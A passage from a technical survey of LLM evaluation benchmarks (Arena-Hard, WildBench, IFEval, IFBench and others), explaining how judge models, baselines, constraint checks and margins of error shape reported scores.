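This filter favours technical requests. A request for a short story can be specific, complex and creative and still lose points on domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may bias the benchmark towards technical fields.

The original set-up again uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Arena explains that most of the prompts require expert knowledge to judge and that hiring experts would cost too much. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then checks the other two answers for mistakes and omissions, and considers whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and, where it matters, creative. These instructions favour concision, whereas MT-Bench's list level of detail as a merit.

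The judge chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer through a tie to a clear win for the other. It compares the answers to each prompt twice, swapping their order, so that any bias towards the first answer cancels out. This gives each model 1,000 verdicts.

Li and colleagues convert the verdicts into a score with the Bradley-Terry model, counting clear losses more heavily than narrow ones. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's model from March 2023. Because each model plays only the baseline, its rating contains the same information as its weighted win rate $w$:

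$$\beta_m - \beta_b = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Claude 3 Opus, with a score of 60.4%, is 0.42 above the baseline on this scale.

Adding Arena's style terms makes the Bradley-Terry model more useful. Without these terms, instructing Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With them, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

### Separability and agreement with Arena

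A benchmark is of little use for choosing between models if their scores all lie within the margin of error. Li and colleagues therefore measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They estimated the intervals by resampling the verdicts 100 times and recalculating the scores. Of the 190 pairs formed by 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%), AlpacaEval 2 separated 158, and MT-Bench separated 43.

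They also measured agreement with Arena. A pair of models counts +1 if both rankings separate them and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either ranking cannot separate them. Arena-Hard scored 90.9%, AlpacaEval 2 82.5% and MT-Bench 26.6%. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) had first reported 89.1% for Arena-Hard.

The paper defines agreement as an average over all pairs, but this definition cannot produce the reported 90.9%, because Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs and every other pair counts as 0. The published averages presumably leave out the pairs that Arena could not separate.

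MT-Bench ranked the models in roughly the same order as Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but most of the gaps between models were too small to trust. Part of Arena-Hard's advantage comes from having 1,000 verdicts per model, compared with 160 for MT-Bench.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's selected prompts with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts, judging each prompt once. Agreement with Arena was 84.2% for the selected prompts and 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets. Separability differed less, at 80.5% for the selected prompts and 74.7% and 76.3% for the random sets.

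High separability does not show that the judge is right, because a judge that always chose the longer answer could separate models very well. Agreement with Arena is better evidence, although Arena's voters have weaknesses too. All of these figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how well the benchmark separates current models.

Arena-Hard v2 replaces most of the original set-up. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The creative prompts partly correct the benchmark's tilt towards technical prompts. The baseline for the hard prompts appears to be OpenAI's o3-mini. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists that model at exactly 50, which is what a baseline scores against itself, and NeMo Skills, an evaluation toolkit, uses o3-mini settings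 for the benchmark. Scores from the two versions are therefore on different scales.

### WildBench

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws its 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between chatbots and the public, to bring them closer to ordinary use. The researchers kept English conversations of up to five turns, removed near-duplicates and used only the last conversation from each device. They then dropped tasks that three models all rated easy, and people reviewed the rest.

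The requests average 979 characters, about six times as long as AlpacaEval's, and many come with earlier turns of the conversation. One user asks for a beautiful, poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the impact of the G20 summit, with plenty of factual data and references to ancient Indian history.

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which Lin and colleagues compiled from suggestions by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether it exceeds 1,200 words, covers the role of young people and has a clear structure. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist as a guide but is instructed not to limit its assessment to those questions. It has to estimate the word count, although a program could count the words exactly.

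WildBench produces two scores. For WB-Score, the judge lists an answer's strengths and weaknesses and grades it from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade, double the result and take the average, so a grade of 5, meaning a barely acceptable answer, counts as zero. The published tables multiply this average by ten, so GPT-4o's 65.3 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

For WB-Reward, the judge compares the tested model's answer with those of three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat. A clear win scores 1 point, a slight win 0.5, a tie 0, a slight loss -0.5 and a clear loss -1. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 points per hundred tasks against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2. Its overall score is the mean of the three, 35.7.

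WildBench corrects for length by turning a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. With a limit of 500, an answer that wins slightly but is 600 characters longer gets no points, while a clear win by the same answer still gets the full point. Lin and colleagues chose 500 because it gave the closest match with Arena's ratings. The checklists improved the match only a little, raising WB-Score's correlation with Arena from 0.905 to 0.925.

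### One benchmark name, several set-ups

Researchers often change the judge or the baseline but keep the benchmark's name. *Olmo 3* reports AlpacaEval 2 scores judged by GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 Turbo, to improve reliability and cut the cost by about 90%. This change effectively creates a new version of the test, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones.

The baseline can also change. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses AlpacaEval 2 to compare tuned models with both GPT-4 and the SFT model they started from. A 60% win rate against the SFT model would mean that tuning helped by the judge's standards. The same rate against GPT-4 would be a far stronger result.

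Smaller settings differ too. That paper limits answers to 1,024 tokens, while *RainbowPO* (2024) allows 4,096. EvalScope, a public evaluation tool, reports AlpacaEval win rates without length control and runs Arena-Hard without style control.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports raw and corrected scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. DPO raised the raw Arena-Hard score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with three billion parameters, from 33.8 to 44.3. Claude 3 Haiku has 41.5 in Li and colleagues' table. If the two scales were the same, one round of DPO would have taken the small model past Haiku on hard technical prompts. A different set-up could explain this, as could a judge that gives higher scores to the style DPO teaches. Yang and colleagues also report scores on both benchmarks, but comparing their method with this one would require the same judge,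 baseline, starting model and answer settings, which sharing a benchmark does not guarantee.

Changing the judge can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. On Arena-Hard, agreement with Arena was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. On WildBench, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked models very similarly. WildBench's checklists may help by directing every judge to the same points.

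Comparisons within one paper are safer because the same judge usually scores all the models against the same baseline. The result may still hold only for that judge, as Qu and colleagues found when GPT-4.1 scored tuned models below the SFT model.

### How much a few hundred prompts cover

AlpacaEval's developers warn that its prompts may not represent advanced uses of language models. More than half of the prompts ask for information. Lin and colleagues count only 6% as coding and 3% as maths, or about 48 and 24 prompts. More than 20 ask for recipes, so cooking affects the score nearly as much as maths does. In Arena-Hard, by contrast, over 57% of the prompts are about coding and debugging.

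Even a random sample would miss many kinds of request. If one request in a thousand is of a certain kind, the chance that 500 random prompts include none is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. With 80 prompts it is 92%. But a kind that makes up 1% of use would be missing from 500 prompts less than 1% of the time.

A type of task with only a few prompts has little effect on the average score. A model that failed every request in a field with 1% of the prompts would lose at most one percentage point, which is less than Arena-Hard's usual margin of error of two or three points. So a benchmark can include a wide range of tasks without its overall score measuring breadth.

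Scores by category give a better picture. Lin and colleagues looked at a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct tuned with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 44.7%, well above the 34.4% of the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. WildBench's September 2024 leaderboard gives these category scores:

| Model | Information | Creative tasks | Coding | Maths and data | Reasoning and planning |
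|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3 | 43.6 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO | 47.9 | 50.6 | 31.8 | 24.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52.3 | 54.3 | 44.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 |

The small tuned model comes close to the large one on information and creative tasks but is far behind in maths and coding. Lin and colleagues attribute the small model's lead on AlpacaEval to that benchmark's choice of tasks and to weaknesses in its instructions to the judge. Easier prompts within each category or differences in judging must also play a part, because the large model leads in all five categories and changing their weights alone would not put the small model ahead.

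SimPO raised the 8B model's score in every category, by 6.5 to 9.8 points, but the gains may reflect only style, such as clearer organisation or a more confident tone. Greater length does not explain them, since the tuned model's answers averaged 2,541 characters, compared with 2,975 for the original's.

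## Scoring by checkable instructions

IFEval and IFBench score only requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. If a request sets a limit of 100 words, an answer of 99 words passes and one of 101 fails, regardless of how well organised or confident they are. Other benchmarks add requirements that need a reader, such as a touch of humour or a good summary, so they need a judge model again.

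### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify. The constraints cover surface features such as keywords, length, layout, language, capital letters and punctuation. A prompt may require more than 400 words, no commas, an exact number of bullet points, or a closing phrase with nothing after it. The same type of constraint can vary between prompts, so one may require 450 to 500 words and another 350 to 400.

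The researchers wrote the benchmark's 541 prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of simple requests. Random choice can produce illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to identify these prompts and removed them. They also had a model reword the remaining prompts, because if each constraint were always worded the same way, a tested model might score well only because it handled that wording well. Finally, the researchers checked and edited every prompt by hand.

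The program checks only the listed constraints. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer should include a name, a location and a year, and must be under 487 words. The sample answer, which gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, passes. An answer with the wrong name or only a single word would also pass, because the program checks only the word limit for this prompt.

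### Four ways to count the same answers

Exact checks can reject answers that most people would accept. For example, a model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text then break the match with the required phrase, so the answer fails IFEval's strict criterion.

The loose criterion applies the same check to eight versions of the answer: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. If any version passes, the constraint counts as met. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an answer correctly written in the JSON data format that fails the strict check because it follows a preamble such as "Sure, here is the answer:", but passes the loose one. However, removing the first line may also let an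 answer that exceeds its word limit pass, so Zhou and colleagues use the loose score only as a supplement.

Accuracy also depends on the unit. Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction, so "instruction level" means counting constraints one by one, while "prompt level" means counting prompts whose constraints the model met in full. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to prompt $i$ meets its $j$-th constraint and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ prompts and $n_i$ constraints in prompt $i$:

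$$\text{instruction level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{prompt level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a title, no commas and at most 200 words, and the answer lacks only the title. It scores 2/3 at instruction level and 0 at prompt level. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes 90% of prompts with one constraint but only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of those with three. Prompt-level accuracy therefore falls as prompts include more constraints, even if the model's accuracy on each constraint stays the same.

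GPT-4's answers from November 2023 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under the strict criterion, and 79.3% and 85.4% under the loose one. Researchers differ in which of these figures they publish, so an unlabeled IFEval score could be any of the four or their average. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* gives only prompt-level strict accuracy. Li and colleagues report strict accuracy at both levels in their paper on cross-relational preference learning. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four figures and describes this as the standard protocol. That average is 81.3% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model whose prompt-level strict score is 43.1%.

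### IFBench

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Developers had trained models on these constraints. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes making training data by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

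IFBench replaces the list with 58 new constraint types in seven categories. The largest are format, with 14 types, and words, with 13. One constraint allows only words whose length is a prime number, another requires two statements for every question, and a third requires every $N$th word to be French. Some ideas came from people outside the team, who described constraints they had tried on language models. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills, then kept only those that a Python program could easily check.

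Eleven of the types, grouped as "custom," are complete tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7. For the other 47, the researchers added constraints to real requests left out of the public release of WildChat, the collection behind WildBench. People checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and, like IFEval, uses strict and loose accuracy.

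In the single-turn form, the user gives the request and the constraints together. In the multi-turn form, the conversation already contains a request and an answer, and the user asks the model to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint. The multi-turn form is closer to editing, since the model already has the content.

A constraint can also work against the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Some models write a usable recipe but repeat a few words. Others obey the rule but spoil the recipe, and IFBench gives credit only to these. The researchers checked the prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could not satisfy both the task and the constraint. They also acknowledge that some constraints look contrived and that many constraints in ordinary use are hard to check. Training on such checks can teach a model to prioritize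 the constraint over the task.

IFBench's value as a test of transfer depends on how new its constraints are. Pyatkin and colleagues published 29 further types for training, which they describe as separate from the test. Most of the test types have no close match among these 29, but several do. Both sets include placing a given keyword as the $m$th word of the $n$th sentence, and both require palindromes, one in training and ten in the test. IFEval already had prompts that require one of several fixed options as the answer, and IFBench adds a ban on explanations. After training on IFEval's types and the 29 new ones, a higher IFBench score would mix transfer to new kinds of constraint with practice on near copies, and only scores for each type could separate the two.

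### Requirements that need a reader

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks each instruction into yes/no questions, so it can score requirements that no simple program can check. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and, harder for a program to check, whether the summary covers their key points. If one review runs to two sentences but everything else is right, the answer scores 7/8.

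InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Its score is the share of questions answered yes, which is calculated the same way as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy. About half of the instructions come from an existing dataset and have 2.7 requirements on average. Experts wrote the harder half, which covers 72 fields and averages 6.3 requirements per instruction.

The questions made human graders more consistent. Three experts assessed five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with marks from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on which answer was better was 0.28 with marks and 0.53 with questions. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, for $19 instead of an estimated $1,416.

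All six models in InFoBench's main test did better on content and style constraints than on numerical and linguistic ones, while the subject of the request made little difference for most of them. A benchmark could therefore cover dozens of subjects and still miss a model's weak points if it used only a few kinds of constraint. InFoBench's questions cover only what the instruction states, so a false claim doesn't lower a model's score unless it breaks a stated requirement.

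*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes instructions harder by adding one constraint at a time. A request for five film recommendations becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. Other series add background facts, style requirements or formatting rules, or put misleading examples in the prompt. The benchmark contains 820 instructions.

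At each level, FollowBench reports the share of answers that meet every constraint and the share of individual constraints met, which correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. A third measure counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first, so a model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 on this measure.

GPT-4's results also show that constraints are far from independent. At level five, it met 72.3% of the individual constraints. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have met all five constraints in about $0.723^5$, or 20%, of the prompts. It met all five in 61.9%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain prompts. If the same holds for IFEval, a model that meets 90% of constraints should pass more than 73% ($0.9^3$) of the prompts with three.

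FollowBench uses programs to grade tasks with fixed answers and GPT-4 to grade open-ended ones. GPT-4 is given every earlier version of the instruction, which helps it identify each added constraint. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with expert graders 88% of the time. When it instead rated general quality out of ten, with scores above five counted as passes, agreement fell to 67%, which suggests that overall quality ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer met its constraints.

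Instructions can also have a structure. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, present ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine 19 kinds of constraint in lists, sequences and branches. One prompt asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the work contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese. For the Mona Lisa, an English answer takes the wrong branch. ComplexBench then fails it on every question that depends on the branch, however good the description is. If $r_q$ is 1 when question $q$ passes on its own, the final result is

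$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \,\in\, \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

where $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions that $q$ depends on. GPT-4 passed 88% of the questions on plain lists of constraints but 68% where sequences and branches occurred together. Wen and colleagues found few such structures in a sample of everyday requests to a large chat service, and more in requests from business and research users.

The grading combines both methods. To check a summary's length, for example, a language model extracts the summary from the answer, and a program then counts the words. On questions that a program can settle, this combination agreed with people 95% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4 alone. The difference suggests that WildBench loses some accuracy by leaving word counts to its judge.

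### Long conversations and expert criteria

Someone planning a children's film festival may tell a model at the start never to suggest films with an age rating of 15 or 18, and expect it to remember this several messages later. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests such cases with 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In 69 of them, the model has to keep following an instruction from the first message. In 113, it has to use a fact the user mentioned earlier. The rest test whether it can keep track of several versions of a document, and whether it stands by its earlier statements when the user contradicts them.

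In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The grader needs only the final answer and the question of whether any recipe contains nuts. Judge models agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given questions like this, compared with 36% when they had to read the whole conversation and work out what mattered.

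Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models had failed. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%, but this selection lowered all six scores. If a later model scores higher, the gap may overstate how much better it is, because its failures weren't used to select the conversations.

Experts wrote the criteria for AdvancedIF, first published in 2025. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 1,645 prompts, with 6 to 10 criteria each on average. Expert labour makes such a set expensive to extend to new fields. The developers have not released the verifier they built to check answers against the criteria, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce their method.

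### Requirements for one part of an answer

Goldstein and colleagues, mostly at AI21 Labs, object that IFEval and IFBench don't score the main task and apply every constraint to the whole answer. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks, each to write a document on a topic from Wikipedia. Most tasks include an outline and set requirements for individual sections. For example, in an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must cover the tournament's origins and its importance to the sport, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. The other sections have their own requirements.

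Programs check the language, capital letters, emoji, keywords and outline. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, decides whether a section covers the required content and includes any list, table or code it should have. For most requirements, the grader looks only at the section concerned. If $S$ is the share of outline requirements met and $B$ the share of all the others, the score is

$$0.1\,S + 0.9\,B$$

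A document with a perfect outline that meets 8 of 10 other requirements scores $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$.

The content requirements should stop a model from scoring well with an empty answer. Goldstein and colleagues say that a draft with perfect formatting and no meaningful content would score close to zero. Under their formula, this is true only if the draft meets just the outline requirements, because keyword counts, capitals and language belong to $B$. If half of the requirements in $B$ were of this kind, an empty draft that met them all as well as the outline would score $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, still well below the full marks it would get under IFEval's method.

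Leading models do very well when each requirement has its own section. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with outlines, including some with dozens of requirements. On "flat" tasks, where every requirement applies to the whole answer as in IFEval, it averaged 0.71 with far fewer requirements. This drop is hard to interpret because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, also averaged 0.71 on the flat tasks but only 0.59 on those with outlines. Contradictory requirements may partly explain the drop, since the program that generates the tasks does not check all of a task's constraints against one another.

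The table compares the eight sets. Goldstein and colleagues report that ComplexBench prompts have at most five constraints, but one category averages 6.3, so some prompts must have at least seven.

| Benchmark | Constraint types | Maximum per prompt | Turns | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25, all checkable by program | 3 | Single | Program |
| IFBench | 58, all checkable by program | 2 | Single, or a rewrite of an earlier answer | Program |
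| InFoBench | 5 broad types | At least 8 | Single | GPT-4 |
| FollowBench | 5 broad types, and mixtures | 5 | Single | Program or GPT-4 |
| ComplexBench | 19, in lists, sequences and branches | At least 7 | Single | Program and GPT-4 |
| MultiChallenge | 4 kinds of conversational problem | One question per conversation | Up to 10 | Judge model |
| AdvancedIF | Expert-written criteria | 6 to 10 on average | Includes multi-turn | Judge model |
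| LIFT-Bench | 9, most of them for single sections | 80 | Single | Program and Gemma 4 31B |

The number of instruction types in a benchmark is a poor measure of its breadth. IFBench counts putting an emoji at the end of every sentence as one type, while InFoBench counts all of style as one type.

### How reliably judge models grade a checklist

Part of the ComplexBench team later built *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) to test the judges. It has 842 instructions, each with an average of five requirements and about seven answers. Some instructions include earlier conversation or a system prompt, which holds standing orders that take priority over the user's. All the answers to an instruction came from the same model, to limit differences in style. Students marked which requirements each answer met, except where a program could do it. One answer ranks above another only if it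 meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

The researchers compared the rankings of 22 judge models with these results using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 0.609, while people who repeated the grading reached 0.755. If ties are ignored, that means Gemini ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. The best open model, GLM-4.6, reached 0.422. Newer judges may well do better, but InFoBench and FollowBench used 2023 versions of GPT-4.

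LLM judges were much better at confirming that an answer met a requirement than at detecting a violation. On a scale where 1 means no errors, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 for requirements met and 0.68 for violations, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.85 and 0.34. Judges did best on numbers and format, where a program could often replace them. They did poorly on style and background situations, which programs usually can't check. Answers from stronger models were also harder to grade.

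Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both scored higher when they checked requirements one by one than when they compared whole answers. Gemini's score rose from 0.513 to 0.572, and Llama's from 0.054 to 0.238. The reward models in the test, which judge answers as a whole, all scored below 0.2. Preference tuning with such a reward model would do little to directly train a language model to follow instructions more exactly.

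LIFT-Bench's judge, Gemma 4 31B, has the same weakness. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 pairs, each made up of a requirement and the text it applied to. The judge wrongly rejected only 6 of the 227 texts that met their requirement, but it passed 45 of the 78 that did not. When it was given the full request and the whole document instead of the relevant part, it passed 68 of the 78. Even with the error rates from judging only the relevant part, a model that met half of its judged requirements would appear to meet about 78%, and a true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about four.

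## How large a difference must be to count

A gap of a few points between two models can arise by chance. Scores vary slightly with the set of prompts, the run and the judge, so a gain means little unless it exceeds this variation.

### The choice of prompts

A benchmark's prompts stand for a much larger number of requests that its developers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample of those requests. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers passes, the standard error of the score is

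$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate. For a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points either way. The table gives the same calculation for four benchmarks. The last column shows the margin for the difference between two models with similar scores if each had answered its own random set of prompts.

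| Benchmark | Prompts | Score | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 50% | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 50% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | 85% | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| IFBench | 300 | 45% | 5.6 | 8.0 |

These figures are approximate. AlpacaEval's real margin is somewhat narrower because its judge gives probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, and fractional results vary less. Related prompts widen the margin. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each of 250 topics. If every model did equally well on both, the 500 prompts would carry only as much information as 250, and the margin would be 6.2 points. Miller found a large effect of this kind on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

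The formula also assumes the prompts were sampled at random, so the margin applies only to prompts of the same kind. A model's score on other kinds of prompts could fall well outside it.

### Two models on the same prompts

In practice both models answer the same prompts, which narrows the margin for the difference between them. Some prompts are hard for almost every model, and if an unlucky selection contains too many of these, both scores fall and the difference changes little. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

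$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. With $r = 0$ this gives the last column of the table. With $r = 0.5$ and equal standard errors, the margin for the difference is the same as the margin for one score.

That second case is typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the error of a difference is usually close to the error of one model's score. The "one score" column is therefore a reasonable guide when a paper publishes only totals. But Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the rule may fit judges' verdicts less well.

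Per-prompt results allow a more exact calculation. Suppose one model passes 460 of IFEval's 541 prompts and a tuned version passes 471, a gain of 2.0 points. If the tuned version passes 16 prompts that the original failed and fails 5 that the original passed, the margin is 1.7 points and the gain is probably real. If those counts are instead 26 and 15, the totals are the same but the margin is 2.3 points, so chance could explain the gain. Very few papers report these two counts, although anyone who has run the benchmark has them.

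### Running the same test again

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model gives different answers when it takes a test twice. *Olmo 3* ran its benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs averaged 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. (The list names AlpacaEval 3, but the score tables name AlpacaEval 2, presumably the same test.) With these deviations, two runs of the same model would differ by more than 3.4 points on AlpacaEval about one time in twenty. The equivalent figures are 2.4 points for IFEval and 0.6 for MMLU.

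*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures of about 0.7 points on IFEval and between 0.6 and 1.0 on IFBench, from five runs of two small models. Lambert adds that technical settings, such as how many prompts a server processes at once, shift the scores of models that reason at length.

A judge model also adds variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies how much one fixed judge's verdicts vary, and notes that AlpacaEval's length correction cannot reduce this variation because it adjusts the total without changing any verdict.

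All these figures describe one finished model on one set of prompts. Training the model again from a different random start would add more variation, and so would new prompts. Wang separates the two parts that a benchmark run contains:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(A)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}(A \mid x)\big]}_{\text{between answers to one prompt}}$$

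With one answer per prompt, the binomial formula already covers both parts, so adding the run-to-run deviation would count it twice. Repeated runs reduce only the second part, the run-to-run variation. When two models answer the same prompts, that part is often the larger one, so averaging over runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to count if the analysis ignores the shared prompts, by 8 if it accounts for them, and by only 2 to 4 if it also averages many answers per problem. For IFEval scores near 85%, Olmo's deviation and Wang's rule of thumb together imply that ten runs of each model would cut the margin for a difference from 3.0 points to about 1.9.

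### What resampling the prompts leaves out

Many benchmarks estimate their margins of error by bootstrapping, the repeated resampling and rescoring that Arena-Hard uses. Every resampled set contains verdicts from the same judge on comparisons with the same baseline, so the margins don't show whether a different judge would have scored a model, say, five points lower.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this effect on 4,676 Arena battles. Three judge models scored each battle under five wordings of their instructions. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the target and checked how often a 95% interval from a single combination contained it. With 2,000 battles, only 78% of the intervals contained the target. Adding battles lowered that share, because each interval narrowed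 around its own combination's average, which differed from the target.

MT-Bench scores can depend heavily on the judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the benchmark's questions and then grade all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.69 points more than Qwen 2.5 7B on the ten-point scale when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, but the two tied when Qwen was. The usual margins of error for single scores were never wider than 0.27 points.

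Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's score to the choice of judge. Some of that variance is harmless, since a judge that gives every model an extra point leaves the gaps between them unchanged. In the Qwen example it is harmful, because the judges disagree about the gap itself. *CyclicJudge* addresses this by rotating several judges through the prompts, which costs no more than using one. With five judge calls per question, a single judge's top model differed from the whole panel's in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation would not remove a bias that all the judges share.

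### When preferences run in a circle

The choice of baseline matters because a judge's preferences may be non-transitive, meaning that they don form a consistent order. Suppose models A, B and C each explain the tides. A judge prefers A's answer to B's because it is more accurate, B's to C's because it is better organised, and C's to A's because it gives more examples. Each verdict is defensible, but A wins if the baseline is B and loses if it is C.

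A benchmark with a fixed baseline sees only two of the three comparisons:

| Baseline | Verdicts used | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C beats A, A beats B | C, A, B |
| B | A beats B, B beats C | A, B, C |
| C | B beats C, C beats A | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once, and the answers and the judge's opinions are the same throughout.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such circles in AlpacaEval, using 20 models. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts did so on 21% to 23%. This happens partly because judges favour an answer for being shown first or second, but circles also appeared on prompts where swapping the order did not change GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

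Averaging over all prompts removed the cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but the sizes of the gaps were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The two OpenAI models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by four points when Opus is the baseline.

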